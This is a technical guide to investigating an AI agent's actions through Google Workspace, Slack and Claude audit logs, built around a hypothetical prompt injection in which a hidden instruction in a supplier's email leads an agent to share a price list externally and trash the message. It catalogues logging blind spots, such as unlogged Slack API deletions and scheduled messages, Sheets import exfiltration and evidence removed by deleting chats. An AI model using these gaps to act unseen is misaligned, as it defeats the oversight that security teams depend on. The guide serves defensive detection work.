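Google records the automatic forwarding setting outside Gmail's log. *Google Workspace Out Of Domain Email Forwarding* (Kluter, 2026) is a rule for detecting automatic forwarding to outside domains. The copy on Rulehound, a site that collects detection rules, searches the records of Google's login service for an event called `email_forwarding_out_of_domain`. A security team that collects only Gmail's log would never receive that event. The rule also matches forwarding that the company has approved, such as mail an employee sends on to a contractor, so someone still has to check the address and ask the user about it.

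Administrators can redirect mail as well, for one person or for the whole company, and Google records those changes in the admin log. Elastic's *Google Workspace Gmail Routing or Forwarding Rule Created or Modified* lists three setting names to look for:

| Change | Setting name in the admin log |
|---|---|
| A routing rule that changes or adds a destination | `UNIFIED_MAIL_ROUTING`, formerly `MESSAGE_SECURITY_RULE` |
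| A map that forwards mail from one address to another | `ALIAS_TABLE` |
| A custom route through another mail server | `EMAIL_ROUTE` |

Elastic warns that saving one rule can produce several events, some with old names and some with new ones, so three entries may describe a single change. The renaming has also affected alerts. Google's *Admin log event changes* said that existing alert rules would be migrated automatically up to August 2026, and that some would then fire too often. An alert for one Gmail setting could go off whenever an administrator changed any Gmail setting, unless someone corrected the alert by hand.

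Filters that users create in their own mailboxes are the hardest to monitor. A filter can forward matching messages or delete them as they arrive, so an attacker could use one to hide replies from the supplier or warnings from Google. Google's list of Gmail event numbers doesn't include one for creating or changing a filter. Liongard's *Google Workspace*, a feature request on a software vendor's portal, describes the alternatives as signing in to each account or running a script. A feature request is weak evidence about what Google can log, but this one is consistent with Google's list.

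A script can read each user's filters through the Gmail API. An organisation could run it daily, compare the results with the previous day's, and review any new filter that forwards or deletes mail. The comparison would show that a filter had appeared, but not which application created it. It would also miss a filter added and removed between runs.

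## What Google Drive records

Dana's agent shared the file a few seconds before emailing the link, and Drive's log recorded the share. In Drive's log, unlike Gmail's, an investigator can search for a share or a deletion by its event name. But one kind of action can appear under several names, so a search for the obvious one can miss what an agent did.

### Reading files

Drive logs a View event when Dana opens the price list in her browser. If her agent reads the same file through the Drive API, Google logs "Item content accessed", and according to Google's help page, such reads don't appear as View or Download events. An alert that fires when someone downloads 100 files in an hour could therefore miss an agent that reads 1,000 files through the API in that time.

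| Action | Event in Drive's log |
|---|---|
| Dana opens a file in Drive's website | View |
| Dana saves a file to her laptop | Download |
| Drive's desktop program copies a file to her laptop | Download and Item content synced |
| An application reads a file through an API | Item content accessed |
| Dana or an application searches Drive | Item search performed |

In the Reports API, the event for an application's read is `access_item_content`. This request would find the files that Dana's agent read on 8 December:

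```
userKey=dana@example.com
applicationName=drive
eventName=access_item_content
startTime=2026-12-08T00:00:00Z
endTime=2026-12-09T00:00:00Z
applicationInfoFilter=oAuthClientId="AGENT_CLIENT_ID"
```

It would be wise to repeat the request with `eventName=download`, because the evidence on how Google logs these reads is mixed. Glean, a company whose connector indexes workplace files for search, tells customers that its API exports appear as Download events under the name of the user it impersonates. Google's help page also mentions downloads through third-party applications when it explains the API method field. Google may treat exports differently from other reads, or it may have changed the event, but an alert that counts both events works in either case.

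Google's *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024) states that administrators previously couldn't see downloads made through Google's APIs in Drive's log. An application may therefore have downloaded files before 28 May 2024 even if the log has no record of it.

A read event records the file, its owner and its visibility, but not the file's text or what the agent did with it. If an agent copies three figures from a spreadsheet into an email, Drive logs the read and Gmail logs the email, but neither record connects the figures to the spreadsheet.

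Dana's agent may have shared the price list without reading it, since sharing a file requires only its ID. The agent probably found that ID by searching. Drive logs searches made through its public API, including the search terms and information about the results. A search for "price list" just before the share would be useful evidence, because nothing in Dana's request called for that search.

Google's own assistant, Gemini, leaves fewer log entries. Google logs a read by Gemini only when Gemini takes content from outside the file the user has open on the Drive website. If Dana opens a contract there and asks Gemini to summarise it, the log should contain her View event but no separate event for Gemini.

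### Identifying the application

Like Gmail's log, Drive's has fields for the application's name (App name), its OAuth client ID (App ID) and impersonation. The impersonation field should be false for Dana's agent because the agent has her consent. Drive's log also has an API method field, which contains the name of the request, such as `drive.files.export`.

API method is available only for Download and Item content accessed events that come from a third-party application, according to Google's help page. Google's developer reference lists it for `access_item_content` but not for `download`. The record of a share or a deletion therefore won't include it, so the investigator has to rely on App ID and App name.

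The help page defines App ID as the OAuth client ID, but the developer reference describes the parameter `originating_app_id` as the ID of the application's Google Cloud project. One project can contain several OAuth clients, so the two IDs aren't interchangeable. The record may contain both, with the client ID in the actor block and the project ID among the event's parameters. The simplest way to find out is to have the agent edit a test file, then copy both values from the resulting record.

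Many applications besides AI agents read files. Afi, which makes backup software, impersonates users to copy their data, so its downloads appear under their names. Afi recommends using App ID to distinguish its activity from the users' own, and publishes two client IDs that administrators can filter out. Glean's connector can produce thousands of events for one user in a short time, for example after someone renames a large folder. A security team that watches for heavy reading needs to identify these programs first, or their events will hide the activity of an agent that has read a few hundred files it had no reason to open.

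It isn't clear whether Drive's log has the agent fields that Gmail's has. In March 2026, Google's help page for Drive listed no such field, although Google warned that the list was incomplete. In August, the month Google promised flow details for Drive edits, Google's *Drive Audit Activity Events* still had no agent parameter for events such as access requests, folder changes and approvals. However, Google could put the details in the part of the record that all its services share.

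As with Gmail, an administrator can test this by having a new flow edit a file. The client ID remains the safest way to identify Dana's agent.

### Sharing with one outsider

The record of Dana's file being shared outside might look like this. It is illustrative, with invented values and simplified parameters, and it assumes that Google fills in the application's details:

```
{
  "id": {
    "applicationName": "drive",
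    "time": "2026-12-08T09:14:27Z",
    "uniqueQualifier": "48197"
  },
  "actor": {
    "email": "dana@example.com",
    "applicationInfo": {
      "applicationName": "Supplier Mail Agent",
      "oauthClientId": "AGENT_CLIENT_ID",
      "impersonation": false
    }
  },
  "ipAddress": "203.0.113.20",
  "events": [{
    "type": "acl_change",
    "name": "change_user_access",
    "parameters": {
      "primary_event": true,
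      "doc_id": "PRICE_LIST_ID",
      "doc_title": "Price list",
      "doc_type": "spreadsheet",
      "owner": "dana@example.com",
      "target_user": "files@outside.example",
      "old_value": "none",
      "new_value": "can_view",
      "old_visibility": "private",
      "visibility": "shared_externally",
      "originating_app_id": "AGENT_PROJECT_ID"
    }
  }]
}
```

The target is the person whose access changed. The old and new values show that this person went from no access to permission to view. The two visibility values describe the file as a whole. Only Dana could open it before the change, and now it has at least one outside reader.

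An alert that triggers only when a file goes from internal to external would catch this share but could easily miss a similar one. If Dana had already shared the price list with her company's outside accountant, the file would have been `shared_externally` both before and after the agent acted. Only the target would show that a stranger had gained access, so an alert has to check the target as well.

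The admin console can also display a field called Visibility change. Google's help page defines it as the visibility before the activity, which would make it a duplicate of Prior visibility. When Google (2017) introduced the filters, it more plausibly described this one as a way to find files that had changed from internal to external or back.

The target address in Drive's log may differ from the one the agent used. If the recipient's Google account has several addresses, Drive logs the account's display address. An investigator who searches for `files@outside.example` could find nothing because Drive logged the recipient under a different address. Searching by file ID avoids this problem.

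One action can also produce several events. When a user shares a file with five people at once, Drive creates an access event for each person and marks all five events as primary. It sets `primary_event` to false for side effects. Filtering for primary events removes much of the repetition, but five primary events may still come from a single agent request.

### Opening a link to anyone

The agent could instead have changed the file's link so that anyone who had it could open the price list. Drive uses a different event for this, and a search for `change_user_access` alone may not find it. Forcepoint's *Google Drive Events*, a security company's guide to the events its software processes, includes these names for changes in access:

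| Event name | What has changed |
|---|---|
| `change_user_access` | The access of one person or group |
| `change_document_visibility` | Who can open the item by its link |
| `change_document_access_scope` | What people with the link can do, such as view or edit |
| `change_acl_editors` | Whether editors can change the item's sharing |
| `change_owner` | Who owns the item |
| `shared_drive_membership_change` | Who belongs to a shared drive |

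Google's guide to Drive reports shows how to find people added to a shared drive by combining the last of these names with a filter:

```
eventName=shared_drive_membership_change
filters=membership_change_type==add_to_shared_drive
```

For a change to a link, the visibility value shows how far the file has been opened up. The developer reference lists these values, along with `unknown`:

| Value | Who can open the file |
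|---|---|
| `private` | The item is private |
| `shared_internally` | Named people or groups inside the organisation |
| `people_within_domain_with_link` | Anyone in a set audience who has the link |
| `public_in_the_domain` | Anyone in a set audience |
| `shared_externally` | Named people or groups, at least one of them outside |
| `people_with_link` | Anyone who has the link |
| `public_on_the_web` | Anyone on the web |

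A rule has to treat these values separately. AirMDR, a company that investigates security alerts, describes a false alarm from a rule that fired on any link change unless the new state was private or shared internally. The new state was `people_within_domain_with_link`, which lets only people in the customer's own organisation open the file. The rule's author had apparently overlooked that value.

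`shared_externally` can also be misleading. If an administrator has turned off outside sharing and Dana shares a file with a group that allows outside members, Drive still gives the file this value. The group may have no outside members, and any it does have can't open the file.

Drive also records visibility for edits, downloads and other events. A search for `shared_externally` without an event name would therefore return every edit anyone made to a file that was already shared, which could make the agent's new share hard to find.

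An open link is harder to investigate than a share with a named person. The agent shared Dana's file explicitly with an outside address, so Drive can log that address as the actor if its holder signs in and views the file. If the agent had opened the link to anyone, Drive would log visitors as anonymous. Google logs edits and downloads by people who aren't signed in, but not their views. Someone could read the price list in a browser without leaving an entry, so Dana's company couldn't conclude from an empty log that nobody had seen it.

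### Copies outside the organisation

An outsider who can open the price list may be able to copy it into their own Drive. When someone copies a file within the company, Drive logs Create and Copy events for the new file and a Source Copy event for the original. When an outsider copies a file to another organisation, the new file belongs to that organisation, so the company's log has only the Source Copy event, with the copy type External.

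In March 2022, Google began showing owners the copies that outside guests make of their files, and presented the change as a way to notice possible data theft (Google, 2022). The Reports API records each of these copies as a `source_copy` event with the `copy_type` parameter set to `external`.

This event matters most after a bad share. If it appears between the agent's share and the time Dana removes the outsider's access, the outsider still has a copy after losing access to the original. The company can't see what happens to that copy afterwards. Its log doesn't show the copy's new name either, which only the receiving organisation logs.

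The absence of a Source Copy event is only weak evidence that the outsider didn't keep a copy of the file's contents. They could have downloaded the file, which Drive logs as a different event, or photographed the screen, which Drive can't log.

An agent can also send data out without sharing or copying a file. Some spreadsheet functions import content from a web address, and an attacker could have an agent write a formula that includes confidential figures in that address. Google logs a Sheets Import URL event when such a function contacts an address, but a security team that watches only sharing events would miss it.

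### Trash, deletion and overwriting

If the hidden instruction had also told the agent to get rid of the price list, the event would depend on how the agent did it. Moving a file to Trash produces a `trash` event, and the owner can still restore the file. Permanent deletion produces a `delete` event with a parameter called `deletion_reason`, which distinguishes an agent's deletion of one file from routine clearing:

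| `deletion_reason` | What happened |
|---|---|
| `individual_delete` | Someone deleted this item individually |
| `empty_trash` | Someone emptied the Trash that contained it |
| `trash_auto_delete` | Drive deleted it automatically after a period in Trash |
| `owning_shared_drive_delete` | Someone deleted the shared drive that contained it |
| `user_account_delete` | Someone deleted the owner's account |
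| `subscription_canceled` | The organisation's subscription ended |
| `tos_violation` | Google removed it for breaking its terms |

If the agent moves the price list to Trash on 8 December and nobody notices, Drive will later delete the file and log a `delete` event with the reason `trash_auto_delete`. An alert on `delete` alone would fire only after the file was gone. The event may also lack the agent's client ID, because Drive itself deleted the file. To learn who moved the file to Trash, an investigator has to search for the file's ID and find the earlier `trash` event.

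Alerts on `trash` alone would miss files that an application deletes through the API without putting them in Trash first. An agent that empties the Trash would produce a `delete` event for every file in it, including ones that Dana had thrown away herself, so the matching `trash` events would be a mixture of her actions and the agent's.

An agent can also destroy information without deleting the file. If it replaces every price in the spreadsheet with zero, Drive logs an `edit` event, as it would for a corrected spelling. The event doesn't include the old or new values, so it doesn't show what changed. Earlier versions of the file may still contain the prices, but an application with enough access might delete those versions too. Drive logs each deletion as `delete_revision`, with the version's ID and creation time.

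### Actions missing from Drive's log

Google logs most Drive events only for files whose owners have a supported edition of Workspace, regardless of which edition the person who acts has. If a colleague on an unsupported edition owned the price list, Dana's agent could share it with an outsider and the company might have no record of the share.

A file's ownership is therefore worth checking early. Devicebase's *Workspace audit logs*, which reproduces a Google announcement, describes a new field that identifies a file's owner as a person, a group, a shared drive or the whole organisation. An investigator can use this field to find out whose Workspace edition applies, but only for events that Google logged.

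When an outsider owns the file, the record may be in the outsider's log. If Dana's agent edits or deletes a document that belongs to the supplier, only the supplier's organisation logs it. The same applies when someone uploads a new file to another organisation's shared drive. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make the agent read the price list and save its contents as a new file in a shared drive that the attacker controls. Dana's company would log the read but not the upload. Moving the original file there would be easier to spot, because both organisations log a change of ownership.

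Another gap is that Drive doesn't log a download when someone attaches a Drive file to a Gmail message. It does log one when someone emails the file from within Google Docs, and the developer reference also lists an `email_as_attachment` event that names the recipient. A search of Drive's log for emailed files would therefore miss those attached in Gmail, and the attachment's name in Gmail's log may be the only clue to which file was sent.

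The log omits IP addresses for events that outsiders start, so it wouldn't show where the holder of the outside address was when they opened Dana's file. It also omits IP addresses when someone renames or deletes a shared drive, and when a service makes a request without recording an address.

Some events seem to be missing from the log because of how the investigator searched for them. The admin console shows only the last seven days by default, so a search for a file that vanished a month ago returns nothing until the investigator widens the dates. If the company has changed Dana's email address, a search for the new address won't find events recorded under the old one.

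### The OAuth log

Drive's log can include an application's client ID, but it doesn't show how the application got access. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a separate log of each time a user authorizes a third-party application or revokes its access. Each entry includes the application's name and client ID, the user, the scopes and usually an IP address.

The log should contain the consent Dana gave when she connected her agent and the scopes that let it change sharing in Drive. Searching for the client ID without her name would show who else has authorized the application. Both results help a security team build the list of agent client IDs that its other searches depend on. The team could also review each new application as it appears, before it has done anything in Drive.

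The OAuth log can also record individual API calls, including the method name and response size. These entries could partly make up for the lack of an API method in Drive's sharing events. If Drive logged a share at 09:14:27 and the OAuth log had a call to change permissions from the same client ID at the same second, the investigator would know which request caused the share. An unusually large response could indicate that an application had taken a lot of data at once.

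Google provides the API call events only with Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, and Cloud Identity Premium. A company on one of the Business editions can see who authorized an application, but not which calls it made.

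## What Slack records

The only change Dana asked her agent to make was to post the supplier summary in Slack. Slack's audit log should contain a record of the post if her connector uses Slack's MCP server, but probably doesn't if the connector uses Slack's ordinary API.

### The four parts of an event

Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* divides every event into an actor, an action, an entity and a context. Shortened, its example of an application creating a channel looks like this:

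```
{
  "date_create": 1650415188,
  "action": "public_channel_created",
  "actor": {
    "type": "user",
    "user": {
      "name": "Channel Spinner",
      "email": "botuser-T123AB456-AT123AB456@slack-bots.com"
    }
  },
  "entity": {
    "type": "channel",
    "channel": { "id": "C123ABC456", "privacy": "public" }
  },
  "context": {
    "location": { "type": "workspace", "name": "birdland" },
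    "app": {
      "name": "Channel Spinner App",
      "scopes": [],
      "scopes_bot": ["channels:manage",
                     "groups:write"],
      "creator": "W123ABC456"
    }
  }
}
```

The action is the event's name. The actor is the user who performed it, and the entity is the thing they acted on, here a new public channel. The context gives the workspace or organisation where it happened. In the full record, the context also includes the IP address and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser or other program making the request.

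Slack always records a user as the actor, even when software made the request. An application can have its own user account, called a bot user, and Channel Spinner's email address shows that it is a bot user. If an application acts through Dana's account, the actor is Dana. In both cases, the `app` block identifies the application and lists its scopes and creator. The creator is whoever built the application, not the person who asked for the action, so if a company bought the agent, the creator is probably someone at the vendor.

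The scopes list the permissions the application had, but not which one it used for the recorded action. The field names suggest that `scopes` covers what the application may do as a user and `scopes_bot` covers what it may do as its bot.

Slack used to include an `app` block in every event and set it to null when no application was involved. It now omits the block from those events, so a detection rule written for the older records should treat a missing block the same as a null one.

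### How the log identifies an AI

An AI can act in Slack in three ways, and the log treats each differently:

| How the AI acts | What identifies it in the log | Listed event for posting a message |
|---|---|---|
| Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant | `acting_agent: Slackbot` | None |
| An outside agent using Slack's MCP server | An event name beginning `mcp_slack_`, and the `app` block | `mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called` |
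| An application using Slack's ordinary API | The `app` block alone | None |

The last column follows the list of events in Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*, as it stood in August 2026. Slack warns that its documentation of audit events is incomplete, but any program can request the current list without logging in:

```
GET https://api.slack.com/audit/v1/actions
```

### Slackbot

If Dana asks Slackbot to update a canvas, which is a document inside Slack, the log records her as the actor of a `canvas_edited` event. Slack adds these details, shown here with placeholders for the values:

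```
acting_agent: Slackbot
agent_message:
  channel_id: CHANNEL_ID
  message_ts: MESSAGE_TIMESTAMP
  thread_ts: THREAD_TIMESTAMP
```

The first line separates Slackbot's edits from Dana's own. The other lines point to a message and its thread, so an investigator can trace the edit to the conversation behind it. Google's records of Dana's agent don't contain this link.

Slack doesn't specify whether `message_ts` identifies the user's request or Slackbot's reply. This shouldn't matter much, because the thread should contain both. The log holds only a pointer to the messages, so the investigator needs permission to read the conversation, and the messages must still exist.

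Slackbot normally shows a preview of a canvas update for the user to approve. The event `slackbot_ai_canvas_approval_bypassed` records an update that Slackbot applied without this step. The list doesn't explain how that can happen, so the event alone doesn't show whether someone chose to skip the preview or the software failed to display it.

Slackbot can also act outside Slack. According to Slack's guide, outside assistants can connect to Slack's MCP server, and Slackbot can connect to the MCP servers of other applications. When Slackbot connects to another application, it acts as the user who is talking to it, so the other service's log is the place to look for the result. Slack's security overview says that the first release can only read from those applications, and that later tools for writing and deleting will ask the user to confirm each action.

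In September 2026, Slack also began letting administrators connect Gmail for the whole organisation without asking each user. Slackbot could then read Dana's mail even though she had never approved the connection. As with Google's domain-wide delegation, her name on a log entry wouldn't be evidence of her consent.

### Outside agents using Slack's MCP server

Dana's agent comes from another company, so `acting_agent` doesn't apply to it. If it uses Slack's MCP server, Slack logs many of its tool calls as events with names of their own. There are three for writing:

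| Event | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| `mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called` | Sent a message |
| `mcp_slack_create_canvas_tool_called` | Created a canvas |
| `mcp_slack_update_canvas_tool_called` | Changed a canvas |

Eight more cover reading and searching:

| Event | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| `mcp_slack_read_channel_tool_called` | Read a channel |
| `mcp_slack_read_thread_tool_called` | Read a thread |
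| `mcp_slack_read_canvas_tool_called` | Read a canvas |
| `mcp_slack_read_user_profile_tool_called` | Read a user's profile |
| `mcp_slack_search_channels_tool_called` | Searched channels |
| `mcp_slack_search_users_tool_called` | Searched for users |
| `mcp_slack_search_public_tool_called` | Searched public content |
| `mcp_slack_search_public_and_private_tool_called` | Searched public and private content |

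The reading events can also be useful evidence. Dana's agent might have to search for the right channel before posting the summary, but it has no reason to search her private messages. If the last event in the table appeared during the job, an investigator would want to know why.

This request would find everything the agent wrote through the MCP server for Dana on 8 December:

```
GET /audit/v1/logs
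  ?oldest=1796688000
  &latest=1796774399
  &actor=DANA_ID
  &action=mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called,
          mcp_slack_create_canvas_tool_called,
          mcp_slack_update_canvas_tool_called
```

The line breaks are only for readability. Slack takes times in Unix format (seconds since the start of 1970), so an investigator has to convert them when comparing its records with Google's.

Any other agent that Dana has connected through the MCP server would appear in the same results. The investigator can tell the agents apart by application ID. According to Slack's overview of the MCP server, every client must belong to a registered Slack application with a fixed ID, partly so that Slack can link requests to that application in its logs. Only internal applications and those in Slack's marketplace may connect.

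### Tools without an event of their own

The server has tools that the list of events doesn't cover. It could search, read and send messages when Slack (2026) announced it in February. In May, Slack (2026) added tools for creating channels, adding emoji reactions and reading files. By November the server could also schedule messages, upload files and edit lists, which are Slack's simple tables. None of these has a matching MCP event on the August list.

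Some of them should still produce an ordinary event. For example, when an agent creates a public channel, Slack should log `public_channel_created` with the agent's details in the `app` block. The event list also has `file_uploaded` for uploads and `list_row_updated` or `list_cell_updated` for changes to a Slack list.

The list has no ordinary event for scheduled messages either, and this gap is more worrying. An agent could perhaps avoid the event that an immediate message would produce by scheduling the message for one minute later. Slack may log the message when it goes out, or may have added an event since August. A security team can check by having its agent schedule a message in a test channel and then searching the log.

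### Applications using the ordinary API

Many connectors don't use the MCP server. They call the same API as calendar reminder apps or ticketing programs, and Slack's log doesn't mark them as AI. When one of these connectors creates a channel or deletes a file, the event includes the `app` block, which the security team can check against its list of agents.

For messages, there may be no event to search. The August list has none for posting, editing or deleting an ordinary message. The closest entries are:

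- `message_flagged`, `message_moderated` and `message_restored`
- `message_tombstoned`, which the list doesn't explain further
- `private_message_forwarded`, for a message that someone forwards from a direct message or a private channel, or shares from there by link

The list also has no event for an application reading a channel's messages through the ordinary API. An agent could copy a year of messages from a private channel this way and leave nothing in the audit log except perhaps an anomaly event. Reading even one thread through the MCP server would leave a record.

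Deletion is the worst case. The MCP server has no tool for deleting messages, so an agent that deletes one must use another route, and the list contains no event for an ordinary deletion. If an agent followed a hidden instruction to post a confidential figure and then delete the message, a search of the audit log could find neither step.

Slack's security overview claims that "Every AI action generates an audit log", but the published list of events doesn't support this for agents on the ordinary API. The claim appears in a passage about Slack's own AI features, so Slack may not have meant it to cover other companies' applications. Even for Slackbot and the MCP server, the claim is broader than the list. The list is the better guide because the overview is promotional material aimed at company executives.

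### The record of Dana's summary

Slack doesn't publish a sample record of an MCP event. The example below is therefore illustrative. It uses invented values in the format of Slack's other events, and it assumes that Dana's connector uses the MCP server and that Slack records the channel as the entity:

```
{
  "id": "EVENT_ID",
  "date_create": 1796721281,
  "action": "mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called",
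  "actor": {
    "type": "user",
    "user": {
      "id": "DANA_ID",
      "name": "Dana",
      "email": "dana@example.com"
    }
  },
  "entity": {
    "type": "channel",
    "channel": {
      "id": "PURCHASING_CHANNEL_ID",
      "privacy": "public",
      "name": "purchasing",
      "is_shared": false
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "location": {
      "type": "workspace",
      "id": "WORKSPACE_ID",
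      "name": "Example Company"
    },
    "ip_address": "203.0.113.20",
    "session_id": null,
    "app": {
      "id": "AGENT_APP_ID",
      "name": "Supplier Mail Agent",
      "scopes": ["search:read.public", "chat:write"],
      "scopes_bot": [],
      "creator": "DEVELOPER_ID"
    }
  }
}
```

The time converts to 09:14:41 UTC on 8 December 2026, five seconds after the agent moved the supplier's message to Trash. Dana is the actor because the MCP server uses a token that acts for her. The `chat:write` scope lets the agent send messages.

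The application's ID in Slack differs from its OAuth client ID at Google because each company issues its own. Searching Slack's log for the Google client ID would find nothing, so a security team's list of agents needs both IDs for each agent.

The record doesn't contain the summary or Dana's request. If the agent had posted private data in the wrong channel, the record would look the same except for the channel details. The `is_shared` field would be worth checking then, because it appears to show whether the channel extends beyond this workspace.

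### Sensitive events outside the MCP group

A search for names beginning `mcp_slack_` finds what agents did with the tools that have their own events. Other sensitive actions appear under Slack's ordinary event names, whether a person or an application was responsible:

| Event | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `file_deleted` | Someone deleted a file | Destroying |
| `file_public_link_created` | Someone created a public link to a file | Exposing |
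| `private_channel_converted_to_public` | Someone made a private channel public | Exposing and widening access |
| `external_shared_channel_invite_created` | Someone created an invitation to share a channel with another organisation | Widening access |
| `connect_dm_invite_generated` | Someone invited an outsider to exchange direct messages | Widening access |
| `guest_created` | Someone invited or created a guest | Widening access |
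| `app_scopes_expanded` | An application gained more access | Widening access |

Making a private channel public can be far more damaging than posting one message, because it can expose everything people wrote there believing it was private. But it produces only one event, so an alert based on the number of events would miss it.

Invitations to outside organisations go through several stages, and Slack records separate events when an administrator approves the invitation and when the other organisation accepts it. An alert on the first stage gives a security team time to cancel the invitation. The `external_shared_channel_connected` event means that the two organisations now share the channel.

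Slack lists the `guest_created` event twice, once for inviting a guest to a channel and once for creating a guest. An investigator has to read the rest of the record to see which one happened.

`app_scopes_expanded` can reveal a new permission before anyone has used it. If Dana's agent started with permission to search and later gained `chat:write`, this event would show when it became able to post in her name.

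Two other events are easy to misread. Slack logs `file_downloaded` both when someone views a file inside Slack and when they save a copy, whereas Drive logs the two separately. A rule copied from Drive that counts downloads would therefore also fire when people only view files. A `channel_retention_changed` event can be more than routine administration, because a shorter retention period can lead Slack to delete a channel's older messages without anyone deleting them one by one.

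### Limits of the Audit Logs API

Slack provides audit logs only on its Enterprise plans. On any other plan, a request to the API returns the error `feature_not_enabled`, and none of the events described here are available.

Even Enterprise customers get only a subset of Slack's audit events through the API, according to Slack. Salesforce, Slack's owner, counts more than 150 types of event, but the API can't be used to monitor the content of messages or files. The record of Dana's summary could show that her agent sent a message, but an investigator would have to open the channel to read it.

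If someone has since edited or deleted the message, Slack's Discovery API may help recover it. According to Slack's guide, this separate service lets an organisation's owners send messages and files to an approved outside tool, including edited and deleted content that retention policies or legal holds have preserved. This can recover some of what the audit log leaves out, but only if the organisation sets up the service before the evidence disappears.

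Searches are a partial exception, because administrators can export the terms that members searched for in the last 90 days, according to Slack's help article on audit logs. The article doesn't mention searches by outside agents, so a company should have its agent search for an unusual word and check whether the word appears in the export.

The API accepts only a token that belongs to an owner of the whole organisation. The owner has to install the monitoring application across the organisation, not in a single workspace. It would be sensible to test the connection whenever an owner leaves, since their departure could cut off the application. People who only need to look something up can use Slack's audit log page, which is also open to members with the audit logs administrator role.

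Slack allows about 50 calls a minute and counts them across the organisation, not for each application. If a company runs two monitoring products and a script of its own, all three share the allowance. A single call can return up to 9,999 events, so a well-designed program should rarely reach the limit, but a program that makes a separate call for every user might.

The lack of a filter for applications is more of a nuisance. A program can filter events by time, action, actor and entity, but not by the ID in the `app` block. Putting the agent's ID in the entity filter would find actions that someone took on the application, such as installing it, rather than actions the application took. To find everything Dana's agent did in Slack, the security team has to download her events and filter them itself. An agent with its own bot user is easier to search for, because the bot's ID works in the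 actor filter.

### Anomaly events

Slack's log also includes events with the action `anomaly`, which appear when Slack's own analysis finds something unusual about what a user or an application did. Each has one or more reason codes. These come from Slack's *Anomalous events*:

| Reason | What Slack noticed |
|---|---|
| `ip_address` | A token in use from an unusual address |
| `unexpected_api_call_volume` | More API calls than a browser or Slack's own app would make |
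| `unexpected_message_deletion` | Unusual deletion, such as a user deleting too many messages |
| `excessive_file_shares` | A user sharing too many files |
| `search_volume` | Searches in suspicious circumstances |
| `unexpected_scraping` | A tool that can copy large amounts of data quickly |

Slack's API guide describes an internal system that looks for anomalies in real time, but it also states that Slack does not perform "any kind of automated intrusion detection". The two statements are compatible if intrusion detection means determining that someone has broken in. Slack's system can flag that Dana's token is in use on a new network, but it doesn't determine whether a thief has the token or Dana is travelling.

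Slack's engineers similarly advise companies to investigate anomalies and generally not to treat them directly as incidents. Still, "any kind" is too strong, because one of the checks compares IP addresses with a list of those linked to earlier threats, which many security vendors would call intrusion detection.

Agents can trigger these events during normal work. An `ip_address` anomaly can include the detail `cloud-asn`, which means the address belongs to a cloud provider's network and may be unexpected for a person. An ASN, or autonomous system number, identifies a network on the internet. Dana's agent runs on its maker's servers and uses her token, so it could fit that description every day.

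Administrators can stop such alarms by adding trusted networks to an allow-list. It is safer to add only the addresses that the agent's maker uses. Trusting a whole cloud provider would be a mistake, because an attacker with a stolen token could rent a server from it. Each update replaces the previous list, so an administrator who sends only the new addresses will delete the old ones.

Several anomalies together are stronger evidence than one. Slack's engineers say that a change of user agent around the time of an unusual number of downloads may indicate a scraping tool. If the address or the session also looks wrong, an outsider may have stolen the user's session cookie, the small file that keeps someone signed in. Slack can automatically end a user's sessions after some anomalies, but it excludes applications from this.

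A company that can't handle the full audit log might collect only anomaly events, which are typically at least 100 times rarer than other audit events. It would then probably miss a prompt injection like the one in Dana's case, which needs only a few requests from an application and an address that Slack has seen before. If the hidden instruction had also made the agent post a message in Slack through the MCP server, the `mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called` event would probably be its only trace in the audit log.

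## The agent platform's records and how to match them

The Gmail, Drive and Slack logs show what Dana's agent did on 8 December, but not her request or the hidden instruction in the supplier's message. The agent trace, which the agent's platform keeps, can contain both. Before using a trace to explain a log entry, an investigator must confirm that the two describe the same action.

### What a trace needs to contain

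| Part of the trace | In Dana's case | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Summarise unread supplier email and post the summary in Slack | Which actions she wanted |
| Content read | The supplier's message, including the hidden text | Where an unrequested action may have come from |
| Tool name and arguments | Share `PRICE_LIST_ID` with `files@outside.example` | What the agent tried to do |
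| Approval | No prompt shown | Whether a person agreed to this call |
| Result | Success | Whether the service carried it out |
| Session | An ID common to every step of the job | Which calls belong together |
| Time | 10:14:26 in Berlin | Which log entries could match |

The tool call's arguments matter most for matching. If the trace shows only that the agent called a sharing tool, the call could match any share in Drive's log at about that time. If the trace also includes the file ID and the outside address, probably only one share will match.

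The content matters most for explaining the action. Without the supplier's message, the agent seems to have picked an outside address for no reason, which looks like an error by the agent.

A trace can also contain failed attempts. If Drive had refused the share because the company blocks outside sharing, Drive's log might have no entry for it, but the trace would still have the call, its arguments and the error.

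### What Claude's export contains

Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes the main export for companies on Claude's Enterprise plan. The export includes an activity feed of events, such as a user creating a chat. Companies can get the content of chats and sessions through separate requests. A session is one conversation in a product such as Claude Code (a programming agent) or Cowork (an agent for office work).

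Connector calls are in the content. For each call in a chat, Anthropic's *Messages* lists the tool's name and arguments, the connector's name and the address of its MCP server. If Dana had used Claude, the record of the share might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_SHARE",
  "name": "share_file",
  "integration_name": "Drive connector",
  "mcp_server_url": "https://mcp.example.com/drive",
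  "input": "{\"file_id\":\"PRICE_LIST_ID\", ...}",
  "truncated": false
}
```

A second block contains the result, an error flag and the ID of the call it answers.

Session transcripts have similar blocks, but Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says that the export shortens each tool input and each text result to 10,000 bytes by default. A long email thread can exceed that, so a hidden instruction near the end might be missing. A program can request up to about 1 MiB, and should do so for investigations.

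The transcripts don't include images, PDFs, Claude's reasoning or the tool descriptions that a connector supplies to the model. An instruction hidden in a scanned invoice or a tool description would not appear in them, so the investigator would need the original document or description to find it.

A search by tool name can also miss some connector calls. Cowork and Claude Code name each connector call in the form `mcp__<server>__<tool>`. Claude Science, a research application, makes its connector calls from code it writes, so a search has to look inside that code to find them.

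Anthropic doesn't export Claude Code sessions that run through another company's cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, or that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console. If an engineer used either route to edit files in Drive, their employer would have Google's record of the edits but no transcript from Anthropic.

Users can also remove evidence by deleting chats. The export still lists a deleted chat but returns its messages without their content, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. If Dana deleted a chat because it was embarrassing, she would also remove the supplier's hidden instruction from the export.

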